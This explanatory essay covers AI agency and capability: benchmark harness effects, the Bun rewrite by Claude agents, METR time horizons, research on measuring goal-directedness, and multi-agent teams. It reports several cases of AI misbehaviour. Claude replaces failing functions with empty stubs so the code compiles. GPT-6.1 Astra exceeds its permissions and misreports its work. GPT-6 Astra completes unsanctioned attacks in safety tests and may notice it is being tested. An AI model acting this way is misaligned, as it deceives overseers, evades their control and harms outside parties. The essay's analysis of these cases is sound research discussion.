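ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to make moves to discover the rules, work out what counts as winning, and then do it. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model in two harnesses. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, varied how much reasoning the model did before each move:

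| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and condenses the history when it grows too long. The adapter's best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort.

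OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% without the harness made by Strands Agents. Strands Agents claims 99.95% with it, but that is a vendor's figure for its own product, so it deserves less weight.

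TNW's headline goes too far. The adapter doesn't contain the rules of any game, and saving a weak model's reasoning wouldn't be enough to raise its score to 99.9%. The model could already work out the rules, but using that ability over hundreds of moves takes memory, which the harness supplies. If capability means what a system can do when set a task, then the same model in the two harnesses makes two systems with different capabilities. A regulator who tested only the weaker system would badly underestimate the stronger one.

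The comparison is less helpful on whether capability requires agency, because Astra was acting in both harnesses and the 37-point gap comes from better memory. A system that couldn't make moves could not have taken the test, since the only way to learn the rules is to try things. That fits Gwern's second argument, but ARC Prize designed the games to require exploration, and many hard problems come with all the information needed to solve them. ARC Prize also notes that the games are closed-ended and entirely predictable, unlike most of the world, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

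### Who supplied the goals when Claude rewrote Bun?

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had copies of an unreleased Claude model translate it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the original at 535,496 lines, excluding comments. The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. (He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.)

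He ran about 50 workflows, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. In a typical workflow, one copy wrote a piece of code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation itself took about two days, after which nothing compiled. The copies spent most of the remaining time running the code, reading the errors and trying again, which a system that returned a single answer could not have done.

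Sumner supplied the final goal. He chose Rust, decided to translate everything at once, spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude, and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. He had a test suite with more than a million checks, so nobody needed to interpret what counted as success. When the suite passed on every platform, he ran some tests by hand and merged the code himself. He later counted 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and now didn't, all since fixed.

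The models supplied thousands of smaller goals, some of them wrong. When Sumner asked for all the parts of the program to compile, Claude began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty ones. This met the request as worded but would have ruined the program. Sumner changed the instructions to the reviewers, and Claude stopped doing this within a few hours. He describes this as fixing the process that generates the code rather than the code itself by hand.

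This falls far short of a machine that sets its own agenda, but it goes well beyond Karnofsky's tool, which leaves each action to a person. The project produced 6,778 commits, or saved batches of changes. Approving them at five minutes each would have taken Sumner 565 hours, more than twice the 264 hours in the project's 11 days. He kept control of the purpose but not of the individual steps, and much of the speed came from giving up that control.

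### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known measure of this kind of work comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on a task, have a model attempt the same task several times, and fit a curve for the model's chance of success:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{b}}$$

Here t is how long the task takes a person, b sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and H is its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and improved reasoning and tool use. Recovering from mistakes is close to what Ngo means by flexibility, so some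 of the growth came from improvement in a trait of agents.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the test had too few tasks that long. METR stresses that a horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can run unattended. The people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who knew the project would be faster.

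The tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and horizons on other kinds of task can be far shorter. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, and put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

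*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This counts against the strongest version of Gwern's second argument, in which agents pull ahead by choosing their own experiments. Current agents are poor at deciding which experiments are worth doing. They do best where a compiler or test suite can quickly expose their mistakes.

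Evidence from inside the companies supports the same conclusion. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that models complete much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. METR spent weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Yet according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff said that the models mostly assisted researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions. The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. If the account is right, a company can gain a great deal from AI while people still direct the work.

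Models are also getting better at answering at once without writing out any steps, which is the least agentic way to use them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that Astra has a 50% horizon of 15 to 40 minutes when it answers this way. The same researchers had earlier forecast a horizon of about 30 minutes for the end of the decade. Their tasks differ from METR's, so their horizons aren't directly comparable with METR's, but capability is clearly growing even where a model has no chance to try something and adjust.

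### The release that OpenAI shelved

The economic argument assumes that an agent does what its user wants. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking back and sometimes misreported what it had done. It had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a hard task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance the two (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). Persistence makes an agent worth paying for, but it may also lead the agent to work around a missing permission as it would any other obstacle.

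Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra show how hard it is to tell whether a developer has got the balance right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new evaluation, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on outside software more often than Sol, in 29.2% of runs against 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have suspected that the situation was artificial. Even so, a buyer who had seen only the 0% figure would have misjudged the risk.

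If such failures cost enough, they could make less agentic systems competitive. Suppose an agent saves a company $50 of an employee's time on each task, and an out-of-scope action costs $1 million. If the employee would have caught every such action, keeping the employee saves money when the agent takes more than one in 20,000 tasks. But a company counts only the costs it has to pay, and when its agent breaks into somebody else's servers, the damage falls mostly on the other party. The choice between tools and agents therefore depends on liability law as well as engineering.

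Companies also have options between full autonomy and human approval of every step. A trading program can act in microseconds but be restricted to placing orders below a fixed size. A separate predictor such as Scientist AI could block actions whose predicted risk is too high. Both approaches keep most of the speed and limit what the agent can do without removing its goals. They seem more likely to win customers than a return to systems that only give advice.

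OpenAI's next release fits that expectation. On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra over a safety problem, it launched another agent, GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also tightened its restrictions on risky cybersecurity requests, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*.

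## Do AI models become more goal-directed as they become more capable?

AI models seem to become more goal-directed in one respect as they become more capable, since larger language models state more consistent preferences than smaller ones. But a model's ability doesn't reliably predict whether it will use that ability fully, and when larger models get hard questions wrong, their mistakes are sometimes less consistent than those of smaller models. "Goal-directed" means something different in each of these findings.

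### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a device by listing how it responds to each input. They describe an agent by naming a goal and assuming that the system picks its actions to reach it, apart from occasional slips. Starting with even odds, they ask which description makes the observed behaviour more probable:

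$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

They tried this in a small maze where a triangle could move in four directions and four coloured balloons served as possible goals. A device could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was favoured by more than a hundred million to one. A triangle that took 66 steps to complete a 36-step route was still classed as an agent, because simple reactions would hardly ever have led it to that balloon.

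In another trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for another. This path looks overwhelmingly like a device's if we assume that agents never change their goals, but overwhelmingly like an agent's if we allow that they occasionally do. Orseau and colleagues accept that the classification depends on the observer's prior knowledge and on how easily the observer can use each kind of description.

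This gives the test a built-in link between capability and agency. The part of AlphaGo that proposes moves only reacts to the board position, but a mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Most highly capable systems are complicated inside, so the agent description will tend to be shorter whenever a simple goal fits. AlphaFold might then count as an agent that wants to predict protein shapes correctly.

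### What if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition of agency. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. AlphaFold doesn't meet this definition, because it would predict the same protein shapes whatever people did with them.

A thermostat on a wall probably fails too. If an electrician crossed the wires so that the heating switch ran the air conditioning, the thermostat would keep cooling the room on a cold day. The engineer who designed it would notice and reverse the rule.

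For a neural network, the answer may depend on what we count as the system. If the rules of chess change, a network that plays by reaction alone will keep making the same moves until its developers retrain it. If we count retraining as part of the system, the system adapts. A language model running in a loop may adapt without retraining. If a button starts doing the opposite of what it did before, the model can detect the change and press a different one.

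MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that Kenton and colleagues' method gives only a yes-or-no answer, which can depend on how we draw the causal diagram. The method requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", which govern how the other variables behave. In an example where a mouse looks for cheese, the method identifies an agent if the diagram includes mechanisms but not if it leaves them out, although both diagrams describe essentially the same situation.

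### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott and colleagues therefore propose a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it serves a utility function U than by assuming that it chooses at random:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}} \in \Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

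- π is the system's actual behaviour, and the average is over what it actually does.
- D is a decision, and Pa with the subscript D is the information that the system has when it makes it.
- |dom(D)| is the number of options, so the last term is the log-probability of a random guess.
- Each π with the label "maxent" is a model of a system that achieves U to some degree, from hopelessly to perfectly, and is otherwise as random as possible. We use whichever of these models predicts best.

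Suppose a mouse knows whether some cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse gives that move a probability of 80%, so its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0.

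A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to happen by chance. The Legg-Hutter measure, by contrast, gives its lowest score to a system that avoids reward perfectly.

The MEG score also depends on how easily a system could reach the goal by luck. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues scored the best possible behaviour at 37.8 when the goal was a single square and at 16.8 when it was three squares long. We therefore can't compare two models' MEG scores unless the models face the same task.

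The choice of variables matters even more. If the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, every system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for some such function, as in Shah's construction for the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring effects, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. We would need to measure the text's effects, such as whether a program runs or a customer buys something. If we don't measure what a system is steering, its score will be misleadingly low.

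"Measuring Goal-Directedness" proves that if a system can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, it must look at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. A long-range plan should therefore leave some early evidence, which makes distant goals easier to detect, provided that we measure the right things. The paper tests its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), only in small grids, and calculating it may be impractical in anything much bigger.

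### Does agency depend on the frame?

Each of the three methods requires a person to choose a list of possible goals, a set of mechanisms or the effects to measure. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) argues that better methods would not remove this need. People often treat certain features as essential to agency, including a boundary around the system, being the source of its own actions, having a goal and adapting. The paper argues that a system has each of these only relative to a frame of reference.

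In the drug example, we could draw the agent's boundary around the model alone, or around the model, its harness and the laboratory robot together. The enactivists Fourie describes would reject both. They think an agent must separate itself from its surroundings, as a living cell does with its membrane, and that nobody else can draw the boundary for it.

Although goal-directedness depends on the frame, a measurement of it can be right or wrong once we specify the model, the harness and the effects we mean. A car's speed also depends on the frame, and for someone standing in the road, the relevant frame is the road. The objection does rule out claiming that one model is "more goal-directed" than another without specifying the harness and the effects.

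*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) makes a more practical objection, that behavioural measures fail when goals are vague, the system is uncertain or several agents act at once. Most real work has at least one of these features.

### Looking for the goal inside

An ICLR 2026 paper, *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, proposes tests that intervene on a system to find out whether it only appears to have a goal or has a mechanism that stores the goal and keeps it stable. A marble in a bowl, for example, returns to the bottom when pushed, but nothing in the marble represents the bottom. If we turn the dial on a thermostat, it works towards a new temperature, so we have found where it stores its target.

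Nobody has confidently identified such a dial in a language model, but Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for something like it in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, text maps of grids 7 to 15 squares wide and asked it to move to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the grids did not significantly affect its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

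The model was less reliable when the door was removed and the key became useless. It still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a habit from games, where keys usually mean progress. An observer could easily mistake this failure for a goal of collecting keys.

They also trained a small separate network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal with a faulty map. This evidence is weaker than the 58% implies, because a wrong move has a fair chance of being right on a slightly different map. The model's moves also matched the real grid more often than the reconstructed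 one, about 87% of the time compared with 83%.

The researchers then changed the model's internal activity to what it would have been if the goal, or the model's own position, had been elsewhere. Changing a single layer at the points where they had decoded the map had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, either at the text of the map or just before the model gave its move. So the internal activity contains information about the goal, but we can't yet say that the model uses the part researchers can read to choose its moves.

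### Do models use their full abilities?

A model may fail because it can't do a task or because it doesn't use what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing each model with itself:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

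R is the result on the task. A score of 0 means the model did no better than random choice, and 1 means it made full use of its abilities, even if the result wasn't perfect.

In one task, the model has up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and must stack two of them into the tallest possible tower. There is no limit on how often it can measure a block, but each reading has an error of about 10%, so an accurate estimate takes repeated measurements. To find out how well a model can measure, Everitt and colleagues had it estimate the height of a single block in a separate task. They then simulated the tower it would build if it always measured that well.

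Two blocks chosen at random from five make a tower that averages 15 centimetres, and the tallest two make one that averages 17.5. Suppose a model would average 17 if it measured the blocks as well as it can, but it actually averages 16.5. Its goal-directedness score is its actual gain over random choice, 1.5 centimetres, divided by the 2 centimetres it could have gained, or 0.75. If it averaged 17, it would score 1, even though its towers would still be shorter than the best possible.

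The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

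More capable models were not reliably more goal-directed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, so the goal-directedness score seems to reflect the model and not just the task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

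Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which could make them look lazy. A model with that training would be balancing one aim against another. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and they measure only how directed a model is towards the goal in the prompt.

They also had to leave out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before acting, because these models often invented the results of their own actions. This is a serious gap because Yudkowsky and Soares expect persistence to come from reinforcement learning on hard problems. OpenAI later said that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy", which describes much the same trait and suggests that persistence can change a good deal between versions.

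### Preferences that fit on one scale

The best-known evidence that goals grow with capability comes from Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave models pairs of possible outcomes, asked which they preferred, and tested whether a single scale of utilities could explain the answers. Their statistical model gives each outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

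Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between two utilities into a probability. Suppose a model picks A over B 84% of the time and B over C 84% of the time, and every outcome has the same variance. It should then pick A over C about 98% of the time. If it picks A over C only 60% of the time, its choices do not fit a single utility scale.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' answers fitted a utility function better and contained fewer preference cycles, and that their choices between gambles came closer to maximizing expected utility. They concluded that models develop value systems as they scale. Some of these values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o implicitly valued human lives differently depending on the person's country.

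One criticism is that the method forces a model to pick A or B, with no option for "no preference", so it can't detect the preferential gaps that Thornley describes. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and average the answers, so a model that always picks whichever option comes first looks the same as one that values both options equally.

The answers may also depend on the wording, although a stable goal should persist when the format of the questions changes. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the cultural preferences researchers attribute to language models were unstable under such changes.

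The study does provide evidence that models' stated preferences are not just noise, but even perfectly stable answers would not show that a model acts on them. A larger model would presumably also give more consistent answers about which of two animals is heavier, because it has learned more about animals, and that consistency would not be evidence of a goal. It has likewise learned more about what people tend to call better or worse, which could make its stated preferences more consistent. To show the kind of goals that worry people, the same utilities would have to predict what a model does when it has tools and nobody is asking for its preferences.

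### The same mistake or a different one each time

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how models fail. A student who always says that Sydney is the capital of Australia makes a consistent error. One who says Sydney, then Melbourne, then Perth makes an inconsistent one. Hägele and colleagues put the same question to a model at least 30 times in most of their experiments and split its error into two parts:

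$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose two models both have a total error of 0.10, but one has a variance of 0.02 and the other has a variance of 0.08. The first is 20% incoherent and the second is 80% incoherent. They are equally accurate, but the first mostly repeats the same mistake.

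Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This was not only because harder questions take longer. When the researchers split the answers to each science question into those with longer and shorter reasoning, the two groups were about equally accurate, but the answers with longer reasoning were substantially more incoherent.

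Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more coherent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, coherence stayed level or fell, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

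A model can become more incoherent even as its answers vary less, because incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.10, while a large one has 0.02 and 0.04. Incoherence is 33% for the small model and 67% for the large one, even though the large model's variance is less than half as high.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support this for tasks with a clear right answer, but bias and variance are imperfect proxies for having and lacking a goal. A student who always answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia is biased but isn't pursuing anything. A burglar who tries a different window every night has a consistent aim, but would be rated incoherent if scored on which window is broken.

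They also recognise the more worrying possibility that failures could become more consistent as models improve. If developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, greater capability will reduce its other errors but leave those caused by the objective. They don't think their own tasks had this problem to any meaningful degree, so we can't use the experiments to estimate how common it will be.

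### Why these findings can all be true

Coherence of stated preferences, use of ability and consistency of errors are separate measures, and a model can score high on one and low on another. Suppose the model in the drug example always ranks a safe molecule above a toxic one. It might still run two assays after predicting that ten would be better, and when it fails, it might recommend a different bad molecule each time. Mazeika and colleagues would find its preferences coherent, Everitt and colleagues would find that it doesn't use its full ability, and Hägele and colleagues would find its errors incoherent.

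The three quantities may also have different causes. A larger model has learned more about how people rank outcomes, which would make its stated preferences more consistent. How hard it works probably depends more on whether its training rewarded persistence or brevity. The consistency of its errors depends on task length and whether anything corrects a mistake before the next step.

For the arguments about danger, the most relevant quantity would be how persistently a model pursues an aim that outlasts its instructions, which none of these studies measures. Everitt and colleagues come closest, but the goals they test come from the prompt and the tasks end after a few blocks. A model could score 1 on every task and have no goal afterwards, or score 0.5 because it was pursuing a different goal.

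The studies also used models from 2025 or earlier, so they provide limited evidence about the systems that companies now run for days at a time. Hägele and colleagues expect variance to build up over a long task unless something corrects it. They found that averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers, without affecting bias. For example, with a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08, averaging four answers would cut the total error from 0.10 to 0.04. Averaging isn't possible for an irreversible action, but a harness can correct errors in other ways. In the Bun rewrite, reviewers, a compiler and a test suite kept many copies of Claude working toward the goal. A model that makes inconsistent errors when it works alone may therefore form part of a system that pursues its target quite steadily.

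## Can many limited systems together be superintelligent?

Many limited systems could probably be superintelligent together, at least on work that can be split into parts and checked. Human organisations already do things that no member could do alone, such as designing an airliner. But each extra member usually helps less than the last, and on some tasks a group does worse than one of its members would. Groups gain ability because their members can work at the same time, pool their judgements, specialise and share what they learn. Copies of one AI model can do some of these things better than people can, and others less well.

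### Working at the same time

A group of AI systems could be enormous. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same computation. Together these trends multiply the effective supply of computation by roughly ten a year. At that rate, after ten years companies could run ten billion copies of a model for each one they can run now, which is more than the number of people alive. Each of the three estimates is uncertain, so the total is very uncertain.

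Amdahl's law, which limited the value of speeding up everything except the chemist's approval, also limits what these copies could do together. If N workers divide a share p of a task, and the rest has to happen in sequence, the formula becomes

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

If 95% of the task can be divided among workers, 10 workers finish it 6.9 times faster than one, 100 workers 16.8 times faster, and 1,000 workers 19.6 times faster. The speed-up stays below 20 however many workers are added. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends comparing designs that differ by a single agent to see whether the extra agent is worth adding. In this example, the second worker adds 0.9 to the speed-up and the thousandth adds about 0.0004.

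The law assumes that the task stays the same size. A thousand copies may not finish one drug screen a thousand times faster, but they can screen a thousand times as many molecules in the same time. The law also compares workers of equal speed. If every copy thinks ten times faster, any sequential thinking also takes less time, though waiting for cells to grow still takes just as long.

### Voting and checking

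Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the chance of that is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time, so a large group voting on a question that misleads most people will almost certainly get it wrong.

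If 101 copies of a model make identical errors, their majority vote is right 60% of the time, the same as one copy. Real copies probably share some errors but not others. Suppose a shared misconception makes every copy wrong on a fifth of questions, and each copy is independently right 75% of the time on the rest. Each copy is still right 60% of the time overall. A vote among 101 copies gets nearly all of the remaining four-fifths right, so the group scores about 80%. A million copies would score no higher, because voting corrects scattered errors but not shared ones, just as averaging reduces variance but not bias.

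A group doesn't need most of its members to be right if it can check their answers. Suppose each copy of a system has a 1% chance of finding a proof, and a program can verify any proof in seconds. With 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one copy succeeds is 99.996%. In a vote, the ten or so copies that found the proof would lose to the roughly 990 that didn't. Large groups therefore help most on problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. They help much less if all the copies overlook the same idea.

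Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, cite earlier work in which groups of five agents, using voting to correct individual errors, reached 89% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They also cite evidence that debate between models doesn't reliably beat the much simpler method of asking one model several times and taking its most common answer.

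### Specialists and copies

Specialisation can give a group abilities that no amount of repetition would. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had also needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every relevant textbook to hand. A group that divides its labour well can use the savings to support more members, who can specialise further. Genewein and colleagues think AI groups might improve themselves repeatedly in this way, but they don't know how large the effect would be.

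Genewein and colleagues think today's AI groups often gain efficiency from parallel work and not from specialisation, because the specialists tend to be one general model with different instructions. Telling a copy that it is a toxicologist doesn't teach it any toxicology. Different instructions may still help if each copy also gets different material. A model can take in only so much text at once, so ten copies could each read a tenth of an archive and report what they found. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question how much a group of near-identical language models can gain beyond dividing up material in this way.

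Copies have one big advantage over people. They can share almost everything they learn, whereas an experienced surgeon can't pass on skills to a trainee nearly as completely. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the example of self-driving cars. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would take a century to meet a hazard that turns up once in a million miles. A fleet that covers a million miles a day meets it about once a day, and its developers can pass the lesson to every car in the next update.

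But shared learning also makes the members more alike. If the developers draw the wrong lesson, every car gets it, so one car can't be used to check another. A developer who wants reliable votes would do better to train the members separately, but that gives up some of the benefit of pooling their experience.

### Teams of language models against one model

Kim and colleagues tested whether a team of agents does better than a single agent. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and organised them into teams of up to four in different ways:

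- In an independent team, the members worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator handed out subtasks and combined the results.
- In a decentralised team, all the members exchanged messages over several rounds of debate.
- A hybrid team had a coordinator and also let members message each other.

The teams and the single agents had the same tools, prompts and overall limit on computation, so a team couldn't win just by using more computation. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, organisation and task set. The changes below are relative to the single agent's average success rate.

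| Tasks | Single agent | Worst type of team | Best type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

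Centralised teams did best on the financial tasks, where they raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One member could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and tended to search too narrowly.

In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one member looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory, which everyone could already see, and a third crafted the wall. Only the third member's work was necessary. The messages between them took computation that a single agent could have used for reasoning.

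Kim and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between diversity and context. A single agent can see the whole history of its work, while team members know only their own part and what the others tell them, which is always incomplete.

The researchers estimate that adding agents starts to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The pattern is loose, since decentralised teams gained a little on office work, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and no type of team gained much on the command-line tasks, where it succeeded only 34% of the time. The statistical model behind the estimate explains about 37% of the variation in results held back to test it. It is better at choosing how to organise the agents, picking the best option 87% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice.

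Some of the differences are also too small to mean much. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each of eight models, or 160 attempts per type of team. On software repair, the best type of team had about two fewer successes than the single agent.

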